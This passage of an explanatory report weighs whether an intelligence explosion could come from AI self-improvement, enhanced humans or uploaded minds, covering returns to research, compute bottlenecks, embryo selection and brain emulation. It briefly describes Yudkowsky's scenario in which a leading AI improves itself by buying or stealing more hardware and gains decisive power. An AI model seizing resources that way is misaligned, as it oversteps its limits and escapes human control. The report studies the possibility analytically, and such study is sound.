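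In the model above, the first loop has a strength of 1 − 1/r and the second a strength of 1. At r = 2 the strengths add up to 1.5, so progress accelerates, even though the first loop's 0.5 means that ideas are getting harder to find. At r = 0.5 they add up to zero, and ability grows by the same amount each month. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that even machines that design better machines may not cause Good's explosion if returns diminish enough or something else slows the loop.

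Yudkowsky considers a more pessimistic view, in which many problems require exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance. An AI that put work w into improving itself would get back only about log(w), and reinvesting that would add almost nothing. A machine equal to the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve much less than he did, because he and others had already made the easier discoveries.

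Yudkowsky counters that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so substantial gains in intelligence evidently did not require exponentially more selection. He admits that this summary is "incredibly oversimplified". It is also evidence about natural selection, which may run into difficulties at different points from an engineer. His more persuasive argument is that people have invented agriculture, science and computers but have never been able to use them to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons. The historical record of diminishing returns therefore comes entirely from researchers whose minds stayed much the same.

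The number of researchers could also grow much faster than it ever has. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### Experiments, hardware and data

AI research takes computing power, or "compute", as well as thought, because researchers test ideas by training models. If the number of researchers rises a thousandfold and the number of computers stays the same, most of the researchers may have to wait to run experiments. Economists would ask whether the two inputs are substitutes, so that more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, or complements, so that each is of limited use without the other.

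Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes in the basic model, but complements in a second model that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems. The answer therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be to be useful. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they do.

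If compute and labour are complements in research, there may be a ceiling on how much extra thinking can help. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies a standard formula from economics. With K for compute and L for labour, and equal weight on each, the speed of research is (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where a negative ρ means that the inputs are complements. If ρ is −0.2 and K is fixed at 1, the second term vanishes as L grows without limit, and the speed approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. By the essay's estimate, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would therefore speed up progress in AI software by a factor of only about 30. That would rule out infinite growth on fixed hardware, but a year of progress at today's pace would still take only about 12 days.

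One reply is that more efficient software lets the same hardware run more experiments. Researchers can also sometimes extrapolate from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from runs that used less than a thousandth of the compute. A huge automated workforce could also design experiments more carefully, catch errors before a run begins, and stop a run as soon as the result is clear. But Eth and Davidson also give a reason why fixed hardware might slow progress more than the historical record suggests. Each increase in computing power may have opened up easy discoveries that nobody could have tested before, and these would run out if the hardware stopped improving.

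Data is another constraint. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, and that people may struggle to produce useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. In mathematics and programming, AI systems increasingly learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check which ones succeeded. AI research partly shares this advantage. Progress might be much more gradual in biology, where checking an answer may take a slow and expensive laboratory test.

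The loop could also depend on a few tasks that only people can do. Davidson and colleagues found that automating both hardware and software research fast enough could in principle overcome this problem, but Chan and colleagues say there is little evidence about which tasks will remain hard to automate. Chalmers says that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources such as energy, although he thinks foreseeable supplies would be enough for many generations of improvement.

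### Whether intelligence is one quantity

All of this assumes that something doubles. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, divides the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad's quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, growing through recursive self-improvement. This division is helpful because each part could be wrong while the others were right. Efficiency might accelerate without general intelligence doing so, and general intelligence might accelerate for a while without causing such a discontinuity.

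Chalmers acknowledges that some people doubt whether intelligence is a single thing, or whether a measure that works for humans would apply to machines. He also points out that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it does not. A claim of acceleration is therefore interesting only if the measure matches what people ordinarily mean by being much more intelligent.

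Chalmers's solution is to do without general intelligence. His argument needs only two capacities, which he calls G and H. G is a capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability. H is a capacity that people care about, perhaps some kind of scientific reasoning, and that grows when G grows enough. This preserves the form of the argument but replaces one large assumption with a series of smaller ones, because the link between G and H needs separate evidence for each H. Chalmers thinks the link is more plausible for science than for happiness. The important cases of H for the later premises are abilities such as strategy, persuasion and designing weapons.

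Recent economic models include a similar distinction. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy, and allow that only the narrow ones may accelerate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: the same computers can do more AI research, and fewer research tasks require a human. The tasks in that model are complements, so doing more of the automated ones is a poor substitute for automating the rest.

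In the toy example of papers and researchers, AI researchers become more numerous but never more intelligent. Eth and Davidson get around this by counting an improvement in capability as a doubling if it increases the AI workforce's output as much as doubling efficiency would. That definition is reasonable, but there is hardly any data for estimating the equivalence. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, remark that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, an early and fairly weak language model, would arguably have little effect on the world. They think adjusting for intelligence could raise or lower estimates of r, because greater intelligence may be worth far more than greater numbers, but intelligence may also have been growing much more slowly than efficiency.

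### One inventor or a whole economy

Even if the returns are high, they may not go to a single mind. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is a nickname for very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to develop tools that improve one another. It keeps the best versions for its own toolmakers and expects its costs to fall so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped improve other tools, yet by his count at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

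Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system and in 1968 first showed the public the mouse, along with video conferencing and email. Hanson thought that if the plan could work for anyone, it should have worked for them. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much. Useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He also thought that farming and industry had been less winner-takes-all than the earliest forms of life because information leaks between competitors and shared standards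 help them copy one another.

Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors Hanson listed as affecting how far a winner pulls ahead, and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement. He thought recursivity, together with the way early gains make later ones easier, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. In the terms used by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop from Engelbart's tools to better tools was weak, because the mouse made programmers somewhat faster but they still had to do the inventing.

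In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described three possible futures. In an "intelligence fizzle", AI runs into steeply diminishing returns and life goes on much as before. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually does more of the world's thinking, and economic growth speeds up everywhere because no single system contributes more than a small fraction of the progress. In an "intelligence explosion", the first system to earn sustainable returns improves itself very quickly, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing more hardware. He attributed roughly the second view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it. Even this view allows for very fast growth, since Hanson had predicted that an economy run on AI might double every month to every year. They disagreed mainly about how concentrated the growth would be, which affects whether anyone gains decisive power.

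Events since then have given each of them some support. The leading AI companies now resemble UberTool in that they use their own systems to do much of the work on the next ones. Chan and colleagues think that automating the research of a single leading company could give it the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas Engelbart had only a small team. But Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use "residual connections", an idea heavily inspired by work on computer vision, and that OpenAI often draws on academic research. Hanson would expect such borrowing. It might matter less once a company's automated workforce is larger than the whole outside research community.

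### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers have tried to measure r directly for AI software by comparing the growth of software quality with the growth of research effort. Eth and Davidson give a rough example for algorithms of all kinds. The typical class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while employment and degrees in computing in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

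The research group Epoch AI made more careful estimates by fitting statistical models to several fields, though its *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that detailed records of software progress are rare. Eth and Davidson report Epoch's central estimate of r for computer vision as 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson then adjusted for improvements that these figures leave out. Techniques applied after training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and gains in capability might plausibly do so again, which brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. Allowing for fixed hardware reduced it to between 0.5 and 2, a range that covers every row of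 the table above.

Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise for Epoch in November 2025. They measured research effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates of r were all above 1, but very uncertain. They also measured effort by OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. If compute gets about two thirds of the weight, in line with its estimated share of research spending, r is just under 1.

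They acknowledge several weaknesses. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, and counting only a company's staff misses academic work. Outside research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would tend to raise r. They had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant. The underlying model was designed for whole economies, in which research grows by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. Taken literally, it implies that a large enough workforce could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes.

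The treatment of compute makes the biggest difference. Chan and colleagues take central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But Ho and Whitfill note that if compute accounts for two thirds of research input and its supply is fixed, the effective r is only a third as large, or roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Each doubling would then take between 1.5 and 2.8 times as long as the last. The same data can therefore support either accelerating or slowing progress, depending on how much researchers can achieve without more compute. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

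All these figures describe what would happen once AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues examine how strong the loop is now, while people are still part of it. They measure AI capability on an index maintained by Epoch, and calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on AI engineers' reports about their own work, they estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, so by this measure the loop is not yet self-sustaining. But the figure has been rising lately, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold in the near future. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching that threshold.

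None of these numbers applies to the other pathways. An estimate for embryo selection or brain emulation would need data from that field on how much progress each doubling of research has brought, and would have to account for how long each round of improvement takes.

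## Intelligence-amplified humans

Whether amplified humans could set off a runaway process depends on how much a method raises intelligence and how soon the people it improves can improve the method. Embryo selection, the method with the best evidence, adds a few IQ points, and each round takes about 25 years. Methods that might add much more or work much faster are at an early stage or purely hypothetical.

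Psychologists scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The scale ranks people against one another, so it means little outside the range of people who have taken the tests.

### Choosing among embryos

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), a clinic fertilises several eggs and usually chooses which embryo to implant by how healthy it looks. Some companies now also offer a genetic test, in which a laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score. This score is a weighted count of the genetic variants that studies of adults have linked to a trait. Parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence. The test doesn't change any DNA, so the couple could have had the same child by chance.

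The expected gain depends on how far the best embryo stands out from the rest. If someone draws ten numbers at random from a standard bell curve, the highest will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. To turn this into IQ points, multiply it by the spread of the score among siblings. A score that explains a share R² of the variance in IQ has a spread of 15 × √R² points in the whole population. Only half of the genetic variance lies within families, so among siblings the spread is smaller by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variance, the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

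1.54 × 15 × 0.316 / 1.41 ≈ 5 points.

The same calculation gives these gains for other cases:

| Share of IQ variance explained | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 | 15.0 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

Selecting from a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain in intelligence, and so does using a genetic score that explains four times as much of the variance.

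The bottom row matches an early projection. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) simulated ten million couples. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), the best of ten embryos averaged 11.5 points above a random one. The simulation assumed a spread of 7.5 points among siblings, which in the formula corresponds to a score that explains half the variance in IQ. No such score existed at the time, but the blog post predicted that geneticists would identify the relevant genes within five to ten years.

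*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) tested how much selecting embryos with a real polygenic score could raise IQ. The researchers took the DNA and test results of 919 young Greek men, paired the men at random as if they were couples, and simulated the embryos each pair would produce. The score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 3 points, roughly a quarter of the 2014 figure. With five embryos, which is typical of an IVF cycle, the gain would be about 2.5 points.

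These are averages, and the outcome for any one child is very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered a more favourable case in which average parents choose from ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variance. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range is 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of being below average. They also studied 28 large families with grown children. In most of them, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest, even though scores for height are much more accurate than scores for intelligence.

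The scores have since improved, though by how much is disputed. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company Nucleus Genomics announced a model that it says can separate the top and bottom of ten embryos by 14 IQ points. The gain over an average embryo is about 7 points. Nucleus says that the score accounts for about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings, after adjusting for the test's unreliability. Putting 19% into the formula gives 7.1 points for ten embryos and 5.4 for five. These results agree with the company's figures, so its arithmetic is sound, but whether the 19% is right remains an open question.

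*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by a sceptic, uses a large study of siblings to argue that any score of this type could explain at most 14% of the variation within families. That would cap the gain from choosing among ten embryos at about 6 points, less than the 8 points by which a person's result typically changes on retaking a test a month later. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that genetically similar people also tend to live in similar regions and share social and economic circumstances. Scores pick up these differences, which do not exist between embryos from the same couple, and this is partly why they look better in the general population than within families. The 14% estimate does not seem to be adjusted for test reliability, so the sceptic and the company may disagree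 less than their figures suggest. With or without that adjustment, the gain from ten embryos is well under 10 points.

In practice couples would gain less, because the best embryos may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based mostly on data from 2016 and 2017, modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients. A theoretical gain of about 3 IQ points fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Parents also care about other things, such as the risk of disease. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with a philosopher whose company sells embryo screening, discusses why most parents do not choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

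Parents can nevertheless buy the service today. Herasight screens embryos for health risks and for traits including height, longevity and IQ (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). The US advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus's evidence "failed to establish the accuracy of identifying the highest-IQ embryo", and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine has concluded that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening. According to the review *Foretelling the Future*, most of the evidence comes from models rather than from children. The first baby from an embryo selected for several traits at once was born only in mid-2020, so nobody knows how such children turn out as adults.

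### Repeated selection and gene editing

Selection could raise intelligence much more if each generation did not have to grow up before the next was created. Iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman described in 2009, would produce many generations in a laboratory. Technicians would choose the best embryos from a group, turn stem cells from them into sperm and eggs, and combine these to make new embryos. Shulman and Bostrom thought that growing the sperm and eggs might take six months or less. If each round took six months and added 5 IQ points, ten rounds would add 50 points in five years.

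That estimate is probably too high. A polygenic score relies mostly on markers near the variants that affect intelligence, and repeated crossing gradually separates the two, so the score would become less accurate. Selection could also lose useful variants by accident, and nobody knows how healthy a person so far outside the normal range would be. The process needs many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to their parents than usual. They would be more closely related to one another.

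Nobody has run the full cycle in humans. The main obstacle, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, is making sperm and eggs from stem cells. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the method more than ten years away and guessed that it would cost between $1 million and $100 million. Making eggs from stem cells would also let a couple choose among hundreds of embryos in one step, but the table shows that the returns diminish quickly. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and their larger projections depend on the stem-cell technique.

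Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. It is harder to use for intelligence than for many diseases, because thousands of variants affect intelligence and each has a tiny effect. Editing has to change the variants that cause the differences, most of which researchers have not identified, whereas embryo selection can use markers that are inherited together with those variants. Every edit also risks damaging the cell.

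The companies working on embryo editing are still trying to correct single disease genes. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, tests its editors on stem cells from embryos donated by couples with serious inherited disorders. Using edited embryos to start a pregnancy is illegal in the United States. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui for three years after he announced in 2018 that he had made the first gene-edited babies.

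Some of the people funding and promoting this research have larger ambitions. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025, where scientists, investors and prospective parents discussed editing embryos to prevent disease and to make people more intelligent. Several had ties to an online community that worries about the risks of AI. Chemically building a whole genome would in principle allow every known favourable variant to be included at once, but *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that this would cost about $1 billion and take more than 15 years to develop.

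### Brain interfaces and drugs

Genetic methods would produce results only after a child grows up, whereas an implant or a drug could work on an adult. Implants have let paralysed people move cursors and produce speech, but none has made a healthy person much more intelligent. Healthy people can already exchange information with a computer using their eyes and fingers, so an implant would have to improve on this enough to justify surgery.

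Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, presents a theoretical model in which engineers can add unlimited computing power to the machine, but information cannot flow between it and the brain faster than the brain can process it. The brain therefore limits the decisions a person genuinely makes, no matter how powerful the machine is. This follows almost directly from Kitamura's assumption that genuine consent has to take place in the brain, but the assumption is reasonable. It also helps in comparing pathways, because it implies that if a person with an implant became vastly more capable because the machine did nearly all the thinking, the danger would mostly be that of an AI.

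Kitamura's alternative is to connect the brain to organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. They could in theory grow without limit because they need not fit inside the skull. Under the model's assumptions, a larger organoid poses a greater risk to the user's identity, so a person who gained enough from one might no longer be the person who agreed to use it. Nobody has used an organoid to make a human more intelligent.

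Stimulants can make people more alert, but researchers know of no drug that raises general intelligence by much. One reason may be that evolution has had a long time to produce any simple chemical change that improves thinking without drawbacks. In 1999, Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but later turned out to be more sensitive to pain, which suggests what such drawbacks might be. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) uses this example to show how each improvement may require another change to offset its side effects.

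### Whether amplification could run away

Pearce, a philosopher who wants people to redesign their own biology, thinks that adults who edit their own genes could cause a biological intelligence explosion. He concedes that designing children would not cause one, because even if each generation were designed to be more intelligent than the last, the gains would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to accumulate.

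Pearce argues that later this century amateur experimenters will change single genes, then groups of genes, and eventually hundreds at once. Unlike the effects of a drug, these changes would last and accumulate, so each would make the experimenter better at planning the next. Software and specialised AI would test combinations in simulation first, and most people would use simple tools without needing to understand the genetics. If medicine also stopped ageing, the length of a human generation would no longer matter much. Pearce answers the objection that the skull limits brain size by saying that people could grow new neurons from stem cells and reshape the skull to make room.

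An intelligence explosion in humans would require a way for adults to improve themselves repeatedly. But genes have much of their effect on intelligence while the brain is developing, and an adult's brain has already formed. A gene-editing treatment would also have to reach a large share of the brain's billions of neurons without harming them. Even if it did, the person would still have to study genetics or neuroscience before contributing to the next round of improvements.

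Testing is a more serious problem. Pearce accepts that proper trials of genetic enhancement in humans would take decades and that ethics committees would probably reject most proposals. He expects experimenters to go ahead anyway. Skipping trials might avoid the delay, but experimenters would lose the information that the loop depends on. A person who gains one IQ point from an edit cannot detect it, because test results vary by much more than that from month to month. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 3,500 people in each of two groups to detect an average gain of one point. If people change dozens of genes at once and do not share their results, they may never find out which changes helped.

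Accurate simulations could replace some of these trials. However, to predict how an edit would affect someone's thinking, a simulation would have to reproduce much of how a brain works. Anyone who had one would be close to brain emulation, which some lists include as a form of amplification. Pearce himself writes that "the smarter our AI, the greater our opportunities for reciprocal improvement". This implies that the fastest part of his loop would be software, which could keep improving while the humans waited for their cells to respond.

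Growing up and training as a researcher take about 25 years, so genetic methods allow only four rounds a century. If every couple in a family line chose among ten embryos with the score Nucleus claims, and both parents in each generation came from such a line, an average family would gain about 28 points in a century. A mean of 128 would transform a society, but many people alive today score higher.

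Iterated embryo selection could go past the human range of intelligence in a single generation. Each round of selection takes six months, but a round of self-improvement requires the resulting children to grow up and improve the method. Even if the first attempt added 50 IQ points, that would take the same 25 years. Steady 25-year rounds would technically count as a runaway process, since no round takes longer than the last. But the takeoff would last for generations, and other groups would have decades to notice, copy or oppose it. Any discoveries the children made in other fields would spread much faster than the number of enhanced people could grow.

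### More people able to do great harm

A population of moderately enhanced people could be dangerous without any runaway process. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known argument for this in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008). Scientific progress makes biological, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction easier to build, so small groups or even disturbed individuals may eventually be able to use them. Enhancement would speed up science and its applications. A few people in any large population are willing to cause enormous harm, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu concluded that this is a reason against enhancing intelligence unless people also become morally better, which they thought possible in principle but probably distant. They did not claim that it outweighs all the reasons in favor.

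The bell curve strengthens the argument, because a small increase in average IQ greatly increases the share of people with very high IQs. Suppose, for illustration, that designing a certain weapon requires an IQ above 145. About 1.35 people in a thousand qualify. If everyone gained 5 points, about 3.8 in a thousand would, nearly three times as many. But according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, IVF is unlikely ever to account for more than about 10% of births in the United States. If only a tenth of the population gained 5 points, the number above the threshold would rise by about 18%.

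The same shift would produce more people able to develop vaccines and detect plots. Enhancement therefore increases the risk only if it helps attackers more than defenders. This may be true of pathogens, since a defender has to protect everyone while an attacker needs to succeed only once. But attackers also need materials, practical skill and often accomplices, which a higher IQ does not supply.

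Defenders of enhancement have given several replies. The philosopher John Harris argued in 2011 that better reasoning is itself a moral improvement, since much of the harm people do comes from prejudice and false beliefs. This is plausible for many ordinary wrongs, but not for an attack by someone who understands the consequences and wants them. Elizabeth Fenton, a bioethicist, pointed out in 2010 that moral enhancement would require scientific progress, so holding back cognitive enhancement could delay the remedy that Persson and Savulescu want. Her reply works best if the remedy would arrive before the weapons, which nobody can be confident of.

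Pearce agrees that human nature is dangerous, but he concludes that leaving it unchanged is a greater threat than a runaway AI. He writes that people killed more than 100 million other people in the twentieth century and now spend over a trillion dollars a year on weapons. This is a good argument for changing people's motives, if anyone finds a safe way to do so, but it gives little support to raising intelligence alone. On that point Pearce is closer to Persson and Savulescu than to an enthusiast for embryo screening.

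### An enhanced elite and faster science

The elite that worried Vinge's reviewer would probably begin with unequal access. Live Science notes that polygenic scores work poorly for people whose ancestry is missing from the data, mainly non-Europeans, so even free access would not benefit everyone equally. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, describes how screening companies press parents to help their children compete from the beginning of life. A gain of a few points would hardly create a ruling class, but *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* predicts that if current IVF patients could select for intelligence among hundreds of embryos, their children would dominate elite positions in the next generation.

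Such an elite would be unjust, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if it became permanent. That would be difficult because a child with one enhanced parent inherits, on average, half of that parent's genetic advantage. To keep that advantage, members of the elite would have to marry each other or keep paying for selection. The danger would be greater if one government controlled iterated selection and the enhanced group also found ways to extend their lives or suppress opposition.

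Iterated selection would cost tens of millions of dollars to develop, which favours rich states and companies. However, Shulman and Bostrom observed that the developers could spread this cost over large numbers of children. A government could then offer the method to everyone, as some already do with vaccines. Defenders of enhancement can therefore reasonably argue that unequal access calls for public provision rather than a ban, although this would give the state considerable influence over what its future citizens are like.

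Enhanced people would also speed up work on dangerous technologies, including engineered pathogens and AI. Shulman and Bostrom call human capital, meaning people's skills and abilities, a major input to scientific progress. Whether faster progress raises the total risk depends on the type of danger. The risk of nuclear war accumulates each year that hostile states keep large arsenals, so reaching a safer political order sooner would reduce it. The risk from a new pathogen comes mainly from the discovery itself, and an earlier discovery leaves less time to prepare. Bostrom recommended amplification for its broad protective effects, betting that greater intelligence would improve caution and coordination more than it would increase the hazards. Some people go further and propose enhancing humans before anyone builds superintelligence.

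Genetic methods are slow, which limits both the danger they pose and the protection they offer. A child conceived in December 2026 with the best available genetic score would turn 25 in the early 2050s. Until then, the child could not speed up research on a pathogen or on a defence against one.

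## Uploaded minds

Each generation of enhanced humans needs about 25 years to grow up and train. An upload running at 100 times human speed would live through 25 years in three months, and anyone with enough hardware could duplicate a trained adult by copying a file. A runaway process is therefore much easier to imagine among uploads than among amplified humans. But nobody can make an upload yet, and the hardest part may be learning how living neurons behave, which a map of their connections does not show.

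### From a brain to a program

The usual plan is to scan a brain, interpret the scan and simulate the result. For the scan, technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues note that this destroys the brain, so the person would have to be dead already or die in the process. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) mentions a route that would replace parts of the brain gradually, but most technical work assumes a dead brain.

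Software traces each neuron through the images from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. A simulation also requires the strength of each synapse, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and how each type of cell responds to its inputs. Electron microscope images contain little of this information. Researchers gather it by recording the activity of living brains, or by switching on chosen neurons with light and seeing which others respond. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses, and preserves labels on the molecules that help determine how each synapse works.

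The simulation then calculates how activity spreads through the network. Many models of insect brains use "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, in which the voltage V of each neuron obeys

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I.

Here V₀ is the resting voltage, I is the effect of incoming signals, and τ sets how quickly that effect fades. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, passes a signal to every neuron it connects to, and resets. Nothing in the equation changes with experience, so an upload built only from such neurons could not form long-term memories. To do research, an upload would also need rules for how synapses strengthen and weaken, and probably a simulation of the hormones and other chemicals that alter mood and attention.

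### How far the work has come

The budgets in the table below come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' longer study.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to single synapses | Budget for an emulation project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | Over $10 million |
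| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain, in several individuals | Low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Over $1 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Over $10 billion |

The human figure is best read as a minimum. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Even at $1 per neuron, which the project's trend line reaches around 2030, the map alone would cost $86 billion.

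Estimated costs have fallen quickly, however. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that human proofreading of a complete mouse connectome would cost between $7 billion and $21 billion. According to an Asimov Press essay, expansion microscopy, coloured protein labels for individual neurons and better tracing software could now produce the whole map in about five years for $100 million. The essay's writer expects many readers to live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades. One reason for caution is that several original goals of the Blue Brain project, which began in 2005, proved harder to reach than expected.

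Zanichelli and colleagues think the main obstacle is a shortage of data. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons of any animal at once. Researchers have recorded about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain. They usually took 1 to 30 measurements a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes in many cells.

Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, and in 2011 volunteers began OpenWorm, a project to simulate the entire animal. The simulated worm can crawl, but it cannot yet follow a smell or learn. One reason is that neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses, so signals do not always go where the wiring suggests. Researchers who activated neurons in the worm's head and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons found that activity often differed from what the wiring predicted.

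Physical limits may prevent anyone from recording a whole mammalian brain in this way. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and applying what they learn to scans of larger brains. A human upload made this way would depend on many inferences from other brains. The original person would be dead, so nobody could check the copy by comparing how the two behave in the same situation. Friends might notice a lost memory or a changed temper but could easily miss a slightly weaker conscience.

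Hardware is a smaller obstacle, though not a trivial one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulated mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. The advanced AI chip they use for comparison holds 288 gigabytes, so one upload would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000 such chips.

### The fruit fly claims of 2026

The boldest claim of progress so far came in March, when Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the start-up Eon Systems had made "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and finding food.

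Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, does not explain the 91% and describes something more modest. The team linked an existing model of about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activated sensory neurons, the brain model ran, and the software read the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. The software turned their activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "groom", and controllers that had already learned to imitate real flies moved the legs. The team set the strength of the links between the brain model and the body by hand.

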